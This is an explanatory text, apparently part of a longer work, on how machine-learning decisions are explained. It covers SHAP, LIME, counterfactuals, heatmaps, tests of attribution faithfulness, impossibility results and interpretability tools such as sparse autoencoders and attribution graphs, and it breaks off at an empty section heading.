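The lender described earlier records each salary twice, as x₁ and x₂. If the model uses only the first figure, then f = x₁. For an applicant whose salary is 4, when the average is 3, the scores must explain a difference of 1. Under the marginal rule, x₁ scores 1 and x₂ scores 0, because the model ignores x₂. Under the conditional rule, learning that x₂ = 4 also reveals that x₁ = 4, so whichever figure is learned first receives the full 1. Averaged over both orders, each figure scores 0.5.

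The conditional rule therefore credits a feature that the model never uses. Chen and colleagues report a real case in which a mortality risk model did not include body mass index, yet body mass index received high conditional Shapley values because it correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure. The marginal rule avoids this problem, but it runs the model on combinations of values that may never occur, such as a salary of 4 on the form and 2 at the bank.

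Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional rule. Because conditional averages are hard to estimate, they then suggested assuming that features are independent, which leads to the marginal rule. Sundararajan and Najmi found an extreme case of this difficulty in a dataset of 442 diabetes patients. If no two patients share a value for any feature, any single value identifies the patient, so a calculation that uses only exact matches gives every feature the same score. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data was enough to make the scores equal.

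Researchers now train separate models to estimate the conditional averages. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses networks pretrained on tables of data to do this, and describes the conditional rule as standard. Chen and colleagues say the marginal rule helps a developer find a fault because it describes what the model calculates, while the conditional rule can reveal that a model relies on a protected characteristic through correlated features. However, only the marginal rule measures how the model weights its features.

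### LIME

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed fitting a simple model that imitates the complex one around a single case. It works as follows:

1. Divide the input into parts a person can recognise, such as words or patches of an image.
2. Make many copies of the input with random parts removed.
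3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight π that is larger the more closely it resembles the original.
5. Fit a short linear formula g to the outputs, and use its coefficients as the attributions.

The fit minimises

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

where z is a copy and Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps the formula short.

The alarm score's input has only four possible copies. The score is 2 with both signs present, 1 with x₁ alone, and 0 with x₂ alone or neither sign. No linear formula fits all four scores, so the coefficients depend on how the copies are weighted. Equal weights give coefficients of 1.5 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂. Weights of 1 for the original, 1/2 for each copy with one sign removed, and 1/4 for the copy with both removed give 5/3 and 2/3. As the weight of the copy with both removed shrinks towards zero, the coefficients approach 2 and 1, the same as occlusion.

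Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to find another shortcut in a classifier that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy. For one message, the influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism category.

The choice of parts limits what LIME can reveal. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", removing patches will not show that it relies on the overall tint. The linear formula may also fit the model badly, even for inputs close to the original, though Ribeiro and colleagues note that developers can measure this error and report it with the explanation.

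Lundberg and Lee found weights that make LIME's coefficients equal to Shapley values, and called the result Kernel SHAP. Kernel SHAP forces the formula to match the output exactly when all features are present and when none are. The coefficients for the alarm score must then add up to 2, and the best fit to the two remaining copies is 1.5 and 0.5.

### The cost of the calculations

An exact Shapley calculation needs v(S) for every set of features. Ten features have 1,024 sets, 20 have about a million and 30 have more than a billion. SHAP also averages over many cases for each set. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features.

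When there are too many features to calculate the weights exactly, software samples random orders or sets of features. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features if each pixel counts as one, and a single order then requires about 10,000 runs of the network. Grouping pixels into patches reduces the number of runs, but the method then assigns a weight to each patch instead of each pixel.

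Faster methods use the structure of a particular kind of model. Tree SHAP calculates exact values for decision-tree models, which are common in credit scoring. Deep SHAP approximates them for neural networks by working through one layer at a time, but Sundararajan and Najmi show that this can violate symmetry. For x₁ × x₂ × x₃, with every input equal to 1 and a zero baseline, Shapley values give each input 1/3. If the network multiplies x₁ by x₂ first, Deep SHAP gives 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, and if it multiplies x₂ by x₃ first, the 1/2 goes to x₁. Two networks with identical outputs for every input can therefore get different explanations.

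LIME's running time depends on the number of copies and the speed of the model. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 copies to explain a model made of 1,000 decision trees in less than 3 seconds on a laptop, but they needed about 10 minutes for each output of an image network.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision, instead of giving each feature a score. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a lender who refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 and explains that £45,000 would have been enough. They propose such explanations because people can use them to understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time, without learning how the model works.

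Usually many changes would be enough. To bring the alarm score down from 2 to 1, the two signs must fall by a total of 1. The values (1, 1), (2, 0) and (1.5, 0.5) all achieve this, so a program needs a measure of distance to choose among them. Straight-line distance favours (1.5, 0.5), which changes both features. Wachter and colleagues prefer to change as few features as possible, and suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

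where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature k typically varies between people. If x₁ typically varies by 2 and x₂ by 0.5, lowering x₁ by 1 costs 0.5 and lowering x₂ by 1 costs 2. The program would choose (1, 1).

The researchers trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They then searched for changes to these inputs that would give each student an average prediction. The choice of distance had a large effect on the results. Using ordinary squared distance produced impossible grade averages, such as −1.6 and 8.4. Using the formula above changed the exam scores but not the grade averages. For black students, it also changed their race to white, which showed that the network's prediction depended on race.

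Anyone who can run the model can check a counterfactual, but the check shows only how the model's output changes. Wachter and colleagues treat features as independent, so a program might propose a higher income with everything else fixed, even if the applicant would have to change jobs to earn more and would lose years of service. They recommend giving people several counterfactuals and considering which features a person can change.

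### Heatmaps for images

A heatmap shows the attributions as colours on the image. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced the simplest kind, the saliency map, which uses the gradient for each pixel. Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and SHAP can also produce heatmaps, and LIME usually highlights whole patches.

Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), works on a late layer of the network instead of the pixels. It applies to convolutional networks, which scan an image for patterns and record where each one occurs in a grid called a feature map. One map might respond to pointed ears and another to stripes. To explain the output "cat", Grad-CAM calculates the gradient of the cat score with respect to every cell of a map Aᵏ and averages these gradients into one number, αₖ. It then combines the maps:

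heatmap = max(0, Σ αₖ Aᵏ)

Finally, software stretches the result over the photograph. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the grid had only 14 by 14 cells, so the heatmap showed a region without fine detail. The maximum removes negative values, so evidence against "cat" never appears. Grad-CAM is also not complete, meaning that the values in its heatmap do not add up to the network's output.

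### Methods in use in 2025 and 2026

The methods from 2013 to 2017 are still the usual choices. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) lists occlusion, gradients, LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM in its overview. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 experts who work with language-processing systems. Eight had used SHAP-based methods, seven LIME and six gradient-based methods such as Integrated Gradients. The sample is too small to estimate how common each method is across the industry.

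Medical researchers often run several methods on the same network. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of malaria diagnosis, uses Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and Score-CAM, a variant of Grad-CAM that needs no gradients. If the methods share a baseline, their agreement is weaker evidence than it may appear, and when they disagree, they may simply be measuring different things.

Software libraries set many of these choices by default. The image experiments in *Feature salience* (2026) used a library's default settings for most methods and an all-zero baseline for SHAP, and the paper states both. Sarpong and Commey want all studies to report such settings, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind the scores. A loan officer or doctor who sees only a bar chart needs to know at least which baseline was used.

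## How are explanations tested, and do attribution methods pass?

A method can calculate its attributions correctly and still mislead people about what drove an output. For most networks, the attributions can't be compared with the true feature weighting because nobody knows it. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that if the true weighting were known, there would be no need to estimate it.

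Researchers therefore test explanations indirectly. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) cites a review that found more than 400 measures of explanation quality, and several studies that found many popular ones unreliable. The main strategies are to scramble the network, delete the features an explanation ranks highest, plant a known cause, and compare methods with one another.

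Whichever strategy they use, testers have to judge an explanation by how well it matches what the model does, even when the model is wrong about the world. If a network recognises horses by a tag in the corner of the photograph, a faithful heatmap highlights the tag. A tester who gives that heatmap a low score for missing the horse is blaming the explanation for a fault in the network.

### Randomising the network's parameters

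An explanation of what a network has learned should change if that learning is destroyed. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced two tests based on this idea. In the first, the researchers replaced the parameters of trained image networks with random values, one layer at a time starting from the output, and compared the heatmaps before and after. In the second, they shuffled the labels on the training images and trained a new network on them. It reached more than 95% accuracy on those images by memorising them, but could only guess on new ones. If a heatmap for a CT scan looked the same whether the network had been trained on real or randomly assigned diagnoses, it could not be explaining how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

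The gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their heatmaps changed substantially. Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backprop with Grad-CAM, also failed. The heatmaps from these two methods hardly changed even when every parameter was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines without using a network.

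The result for Integrated Gradients depended on how the researchers compared the heatmaps. When they ranked pixels only by the size of their scores, the rankings stayed similar after randomisation, and the outline of a bird remained visible even with many layers randomised. When they also counted whether each score was positive or negative, the correlation fell to zero almost at once. The outline survives because the method multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's difference from its baseline value, so the input image remains visible in the heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a heatmap from a network trained on random labels for a legitimate one.

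Passing shows only that a method's output depends on the network. Its heatmap could change completely and still be wrong both times. Failing is also less conclusive than it first appeared. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images and the task. When each image contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backprop highlighted the right object and gave a clearly different heatmap for a random network.

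### Deleting the top-ranked features

A deletion test removes the features that a method ranks highest and measures how far the model's output falls. Sarpong and Commey describe two versions common for text. Comprehensiveness is how far the output falls without the top features, and sufficiency is how far it falls with only those features. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and a low sufficiency value.

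Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can contradict each other. Suppose a model outputs the larger of two inputs, both equal to 1, and an explanation highlights one of them. Removing that input leaves the output at 1, so comprehensiveness is 0, the worst possible score. Keeping only that input also leaves the output at 1, so sufficiency is 0, the best possible score. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines conflicts between these measures and a third, infidelity, which is how badly the attributions predict changes in the output.

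The tester also has to choose a baseline to replace each deleted pixel. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that this choice strongly affects which attribution methods rank highest.

A bigger problem is that a photograph with many pixels removed is unlike anything in the network's training data. Hooker and colleagues measured the effect on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with a network that was 76.68% accurate. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with an average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information, and the original network had failed mainly because it had not been trained on such images.

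The researchers therefore proposed a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the attribution method.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of them with an average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered images.
4. Measure its accuracy. The further it falls, the better the ranking.

They ran the test on three collections of photographs with 18 ways of ranking pixels, training five networks for each condition. The gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than a random ranking, and usually did worse. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image, did not help. But two of its variants far outperformed the random ranking: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which measures how much the gradients vary between the copies.

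Later research has weakened both the negative and the positive findings. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) objects that the retrained network may use different features from the original. For example, the lender who recorded every salary twice might have a model that uses only the figure from the application form. A faithful explanation ranks that figure first. After the tester deletes it, a new model can use the bank's figure and be just as accurate, so the correct explanation fails the test. Hooker and colleagues knew about this problem and suggested deleting features in stages to find the point at which accuracy suddenly drops.

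Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, improved the scores by blurring the heatmaps before running the test. Blurring uses only the heatmap, so it cannot add information about the network. In the 2026 version of the paper, it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons.

Deleting one connected area of a picture makes it harder to classify than deleting the same number of scattered pixels. When 90% of each bird photograph was deleted, retrained networks were 62% accurate if the deleted pixels were scattered at random, but only 5% accurate if they formed a single random rectangle. This may explain part of VarGrad's success. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that the two winning methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread across the image.

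One way to avoid retraining is to train the original model on inputs with parts deleted. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls attributions faithful only if they predict the effects of a stated set of changes to within a stated tolerance, and the developers trained the model on inputs changed in the same way. A deletion test is fair for a model trained on deletions, but few models in use have been trained this way.

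### Planting a known cause

Testers can also build a dataset in which only one cue predicts the label. Zhou and colleagues collected photographs of bird species that are easy to confuse and assigned the labels at random, so the birds' appearance did not predict the label. They then altered every image with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark. Any network that became accurate had to be using the alteration.

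They trained 100 networks with five kinds of alteration, and 70 of them exceeded 95% accuracy. For those 70, nearly all of the attribution should have fallen inside the altered region. None of the five methods tested (the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP) achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, placing on average 69% of the attribution in a region covering 40% of the image, where a random heatmap would have placed 40%.

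Assigning the labels at random fixed a flaw in earlier tests of this kind. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019) combined objects with backgrounds and found that some methods tended to credit features that mattered less to the model. Zhou and colleagues object that a network can ignore a planted object if the background alone predicts the label perfectly. The tester then expects the explanation to highlight something the network may never have used.

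A planted cause can be missing from the image that needs explaining. In an experiment in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, researchers added a red square to the training photographs of sheep. The network learned to rely on the square and often labelled sheep without one as cows. For one of these mistakes, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep, which did not reveal that the missing square was the cause. A method that used photographs with the square as its baseline might have detected that it was missing, but Grad-CAM has no baseline.

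The 2026 benchmark from Miró-Nicolau and colleagues builds on a set of artificial bird pictures in which the combination of parts, such as beak, wings and tail, determines the species. The training data include birds with missing parts, so pictures of this kind are not new to the network when it is tested. The true importance of a wing is then how far the network's output falls when researchers remove the wing. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended this approach to silhouettes, time series and tables. They tested nine attribution methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, and report "significant limitations in current techniques".

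This benchmark removes one part at a time, which is occlusion, so a method that measures something else, such as Shapley values, scores lower even if its calculation is correct. The settings may also matter, since Kernel SHAP used only 25 samples for each silhouette.

SHAP has also had mixed results inside a language model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared its scores for 116 internal patterns of activity with the effect of changing each pattern directly. With a linear model, the scores gave some indication of which patterns mattered, as their ranking of importance had a correlation of 0.26 with the measured effects. They gave no detectable indication of whether a pattern raised or lowered the output (correlation −0.05).

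### The disagreement problem

Many practitioners run several methods and compare the results. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled two explanations of a loan refusal, one in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal and one in which it counted against it.

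Almost all interviewees thought that scores from different methods were not directly comparable, so the researchers measured agreement by the top features, their order and their signs. Suppose one method's top three features are income, debt and age, and another's are debt, income and postcode. Two of the three features match, so feature agreement is 2/3, but neither is in the same position, so rank agreement is 0.

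The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets:

- **Defendants.** A neural network used seven features to predict whether COMPAS, a risk-scoring algorithm, had rated a defendant a high or a low risk for reoffending. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the rank correlation was negative for several defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other.
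- **News articles.** Among the 11 top-ranked words, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs.
- **Photographs.** LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely when they scored the same patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

Results for the fourth dataset, on loan applicants, resembled those for the defendants, though the methods disagreed somewhat more. On both datasets, the methods disagreed at least as much about a neural network as about a simpler statistical model.

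Some disagreement between attribution methods is harmless because the methods answer different questions. Disagreement becomes a problem when people treat the results as competing answers to the same question and have no good way to choose. Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. People can also manipulate explanations to make a biased model look unbiased.

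Agreement between methods is weak evidence of faithfulness. The gradient and SmoothGrad agreed consistently in these experiments, which is unsurprising because SmoothGrad averages gradients. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that explanation methods agree about them, and letting developers choose how much disagreement to allow. This would spare users from conflicting explanations, but the explanations could still all be wrong.

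### The impossibility theorems

These experiments leave open whether a better method could pass. One common use of explanations is to predict what a model would do if one feature changed somewhat, as a refused borrower might want to know. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no complete and linear method, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP, can be relied on for this.

The model f(x) = |x − 1| has one feature, x. Its output is 1 both at a baseline of x = 0 and for an applicant with x = 2. Attributions from a complete method must add up to the difference between these two outputs, so x, the only feature, gets a score of 0. Yet raising x from 2 to 3 raises the output from 1 to 2.

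Now compare f with two other models, g(x) = 1 and h(x) = 2 − |x − 1|:

| Model | Output at the baseline, x = 0 | Output at x = 2 | Attribution of x | Output at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| g | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| h | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An applicant who sees only the score of 0 cannot tell whether a higher x would help, make no difference or hurt.

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the applicant's problem as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that raising the feature raises the output, and the alternative is that raising it lowers the output. After seeing the attributions, the applicant keeps or rejects the null hypothesis. Specificity is the probability of keeping it when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the alternative is true, each taken in the worst case over all the models under consideration. If the applicant guesses, the two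 always add up to 1. For example, tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, and always rejecting gives a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1.

The theorem states that for every complete and linear method, and every rule for interpreting its scores,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

So no rule can guarantee a better result than guessing. Suppose the applicant's rule is to reject the null hypothesis 30% of the time when the score is 0. The rule is then right about model f 70% of the time and about model h 30% of the time. Changing the 30% raises the rule's accuracy on one model by exactly as much as it lowers it on the other.

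The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value and that at least part of the baseline lies outside the range the applicant is asking about. It also assumes that the class of models includes ones with either kind of behaviour near the applicant and straight-line segments elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size form such a class.

Under these assumptions, a model that rises near x = 2 can have any attribution. For any number φ, let f(x) = x − 1 near 2, so that f(2) = 1, and bend the line elsewhere so that f(0) = 1 − φ. The attribution is then f(2) − f(0) = φ. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because we can build such a model as a sum of one-feature parts and adjust each part separately.

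Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that interpreted near-zero Shapley values as meaning that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's measure of patient survival. Under the theorem, the researchers can't infer this unless they know more about the model.

### Worst cases and real networks

One reply is that the theorem describes a worst case. It guarantees that misleading models exist within a rich class, but training might rarely produce one. Bilodeau and colleagues accept that the theorem doesn't rule this out, and offer two results about typical cases. The first concerns models of the form f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a bell curve. For baselines within a certain range, a complete and linear attribution at x = 1 has the opposite sign to the slope in between 25% and 50% of these models.

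The second result comes from networks trained on eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. The researchers trained 10 networks on each dataset and examined 20 test cases per network. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and measured how the output changed. They then tested how well the attributions predicted which direction of change would raise the output and whether the output varied more with that feature than with 80% of the others. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but on the images every method was about as good as guessing.

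Some of the failures may come from how the researchers read the scores. In the test of direction, they took a high score to mean that raising the feature would raise the output. This reading can be wrong even for the lender's three-term formula. An income of 4, compared with a typical income of 5, has an attribution of −2, although a higher income always helps. A careful user would divide −2 by the distance from the baseline, 4 − 5 = −1, and recover the correct multiplier of 2. Integrated Gradients generally did better when the baseline was each feature's minimum value, which makes this distance positive or zero in every case. However, others also read the scores this way in practice, and dividing by the distance would not help with |x − 1|, where the score is 0.

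The theorem does not apply to simple models. For a linear model, the attributions and the baseline together reveal exactly how the output responds to each feature. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the gradient did well on the tabular data because the networks there had learned fairly simple functions. They also prove that the gradient always detects sensitivity to a small enough change, whereas SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail however small the change is, because their scores also depend on the model's behavior at a distant baseline.

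An attribution of 0 is correct as a comparison between an applicant with x = 2 and one with x = 0. Both get the same output from |x − 1|, so the feature accounts for none of the difference between them. A regulator comparing two borrowers may want to know that, but a borrower deciding what to change needs different information.

A newer paper, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete at once when the features are strongly correlated. The lender's duplicate salary figures show why faithfulness and stability conflict. One model may use the figure from the form, while an equally accurate model uses the figure from the bank. A ranking that is faithful to each model must therefore change when the lender switches between them. The paper reports that SHAP's top-ranked feature changed in 68% of 77 public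 datasets. SHAP calculates the Shapley values correctly for each model, so a more accurate calculation would not remove the instability.

### Querying the model directly

Anyone who can run the model can find its output at x = 3 by entering 3. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model directly to answer precisely stated questions, and they work out how many runs it takes.

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a watermark affects a network's estimate of disease. It must first decide which pixels to vary, over what range δ, and how large an effect ε would matter. It also needs a limit L on how fast the output can change as the pixels change. It then runs the model n times, each time giving those pixels new random values within the range. If the output ever differs from its original value, the network is sensitive to the watermark. The test gives no false alarms, because the output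 can't change if the pixels have no effect.

The procedure could miss a real effect that occurs only for certain values. But if the output changes by ε at some point and cannot change faster than L, it must also differ at nearby points, across a width of about 2ε/L. For p pixels, the probability of detecting the effect is

1 − [1 − (2ε/(Lδ))ᵖ]ⁿ

Bilodeau and colleagues give an example with L = 1, a range of 5% and an effect of 1%. Then 2ε/(Lδ) = 0.4, so with one pixel each run has a 40% chance of revealing the effect. With ten pixels the chance is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500. The number of runs therefore grows exponentially:

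| Features varied together | Runs for a 90% chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 5 | about 220 |
| 10 | about 22,000 |
| 20 | about 210 million |

At a thousand runs per second, testing ten features together takes 22 seconds, and testing 20 takes more than two days. Testing ten features separately would take only 50 runs, but it would miss effects that appear only when several features change together. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that no procedure can do much better for arbitrary models, so faster procedures have to exploit some known structure in the model.

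The guarantee depends on L, which developers may not know for a large network. If the true L is higher than they assumed, the network could respond sharply to a narrow range of values that the random runs miss. Each query also holds all other features fixed, so an answer for one patient or one proposed target may not apply to the next.

Above all, someone has to think of the question. Attributions can help suggest it even when they are unreliable as answers. For example, a heatmap first drew attention to the source tag on the horse photographs, and the researchers then confirmed the tag's influence by editing the pictures. But the heatmap for the sheep that the network mistook for a cow gave no reason to ask about a red square.

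## Can researchers recover the real reasons by looking inside the network?

Running a network on altered inputs shows what its output depends on, but not how it computes that output. Suppose a loan applicant's postcode lowers their score. The network may be using the postcode to estimate house prices or to guess the applicant's ethnicity. A court would want to know which, but an attribution method could assign the postcode the same importance either way. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the calculations inside trained networks, try to find out by examining the signals that pass between input and output.

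### Activation patching

To find out what an internal signal does, researchers can run the network on two inputs, copy the signal from one run into the other, and measure how the output changes. They call this activation patching. In the two-unit credit network from earlier, two applicants each have an income of 4 and a debt of 3, but one has worked for two years and the other for one:

| Run | h₁ | h₂ | Score |
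|---|---|---|---|
| Two years' employment | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| One year's employment | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| One year's employment, with h₂ copied from the first run | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Copying h₂ raises the score by 3, the whole difference between the applicants' scores, while copying h₁ changes nothing. An investigator would learn that the missing year lowered the score entirely through h₂, the unit that compares debt with length of employment.

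With a language model, the two runs could use copies of one loan file that differ only in the postcode. Researchers patch one component after another to find those that carry the difference. They are often looking for a circuit, which *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) defines as the smallest part of a model's computation that carries out a specific task. The paper points out that existing automatic methods assume a circuit is the same at every position in a text. But in a loan file, a "3" may be a debt on one line and a number of children on another.

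Patching a million signals one at a time takes a million runs. Attribution patching is a faster approximation that estimates all the effects at once from gradients:

estimated effect = (value in the other run − value in this run) × gradient

For h₂ this gives (0 − 1) × (−3) = 3, the correct answer. But the estimate can fail when a unit switches off partway through the change. At one year's employment the gradient for years employed is 6, so the formula predicts that a second year would add 6 points. It adds only 3, because h₂ reaches zero halfway through that year. Researchers can use the estimates to choose a shortlist of signals, then test those by actually patching them.

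A patch is an experiment on the actual network, so its result is direct evidence that a signal matters. But it explains only the difference between two runs. Both applicants owe 3, so comparing them reveals nothing about how debt lowered both scores. Patching can also miss a signal duplicated elsewhere in the network, just as deleting one of two equal inputs can leave an output unchanged. And it shows where information travels but not what that information is. The meaning of h₂ is obvious from its formula, but a unit deep inside a large network comes with no such description.

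### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers have long found that many of a network's units, which they call neurons, respond to things that seem unrelated. The leading explanation has been superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across several of them. For example, two neurons might represent a late payment as (1, 0), a new job as (0, 1) and a recent house move as (0.7, 0.7). Neither neuron then has a single meaning, because a house move activates both.

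A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses this activity as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the original activity from the list. Its training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ aᵢ

where x is the original activity, x̂ is the rebuilt version, aᵢ are the numbers in the list, and λ sets the penalty on their total. Many papers call the items in the list "features", but the alternative term "latents" avoids confusion with the features of the input.

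The activity (0.7, 0.7) could mean a house move at a strength of 1, or a late payment and a new job at 0.7 each. The strengths total 1 in the first description and 1.4 in the second, so the autoencoder will favour the house move. That is usually sensible, but it would be wrong for an applicant who paid slightly late and started a job fairly recently.

For a single decision, an investigator would get a list of active latents, each labelled according to the texts that activate it most strongly. If one seemed to represent the applicant's ethnicity, the investigator could set it to zero and rerun the rest of the model.

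The rebuilt activity never matches the original exactly, and the lost part can be large. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a single layer usually reduced a language model's performance to that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, agreed with the general point but replied that it is hard to convert lost performance into computing power accurately. Newer autoencoders may lose less, but any loss is a problem for an investigator because the reason for a particular refusal could be in the missing part.

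The labels can also mislead. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "brain activity" that seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. They had run many statistical comparisons without correcting for the number, so some came out positive by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns that sparse autoencoders, and even causal analyses, can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks whose parameters are random. The paper recommends testing every finding against a stated alternative. For example, a latent labelled "late payment" should match late payments better than the best-matching latent from an untrained network.

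Some of the main users of sparse autoencoders have lost confidence in them. Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for the method on practical tasks. Later, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that the team was moving away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" towards problems where it could measure progress directly.

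### Attribution graphs

A list of active latents doesn't show how they led to the output. An attribution graph adds the influence of each one on the next. The complete graph for the applicant with one year's employment is short enough to write out:

| From | To | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Income | h₁ | 4 |
| Debt | h₁ | −3 |
| Debt | h₂ | 3 |
| Years employed | h₂ | −2 |
| h₁ | Score | 2 |
| h₂ | Score | −3 |

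The influences on each item add up to its value, so h₁ = 1, h₂ = 1 and the score is −1. An investigator can see that debt hurt this applicant by two routes.

Such a graph is much harder to draw for a language model. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain that a latent from a sparse autoencoder usually combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinear step, so tracing influence between latents can produce an intractably large circuit. They instead use transcoders. A transcoder approximates a whole block of neurons, computing the block's output from its input through a few active latents. The influence of one latent on another can then be calculated by simple multiplication.

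Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built on this idea at Anthropic. They traced single outputs as follows:

1. Train transcoders to stand in for the model's blocks of neurons.
2. Run the model on one prompt and record which latents are active.
3. Add an error term wherever the transcoders' output differs from the original.
4. Calculate each influence as the activity of the earlier item times the strength of its connection to the later one.
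5. Remove the items and connections that contribute least to the output.

In one example, an 18-layer language model correctly completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph showed three main paths, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path went through latents for outputting the word's first letter, then to a latent for outputting "DAG". Other latents represented being in the middle of an acronym that starts with N.

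The error terms are defined to make the traced version's output match the original model's exactly, so the match is no evidence that the two work in the same way. Without the error terms, the largest set of transcoders for this model, with 10 million latents, chose the same next token (a word or piece of a word) as the original in only 50% of test cases. The test used prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases did not inflate the figure. A graph can show that an error term pushed the output in some direction, but not what caused the error.

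The graphs also leave out how attention, the part of a language model that moves information between words, is computed. Ameisen and colleagues hold it fixed, so they can trace what information moved but not why the model moved it. If a model reviewed a loan file, the graph might not show why it connected a bankruptcy notice with the applicant instead of a guarantor named on the same page.

Removing the least important items typically makes a graph ten times smaller, but it then explains 20% less of the output. The smaller graph may still contain hundreds of items and tens of thousands of connections. According to Knowledge Atlas, an anonymous set of notes on Anthropic's research, only about 25% of prompts yield a satisfying insight.

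To check a graph, researchers strengthen or suppress a latent's pattern in the original model and see whether later latents and the output change as predicted. Ameisen and colleagues found the results "generally qualitatively consistent" with their graphs, with some deviations. These results support the graphs' main paths more than their exact numbers. A more optimistic review on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research, describes current tools as imperfect but sufficient for many important questions. It credits the combination of attribution graphs and interventions with revealing several new mechanisms in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model.

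### The dispute over single neurons

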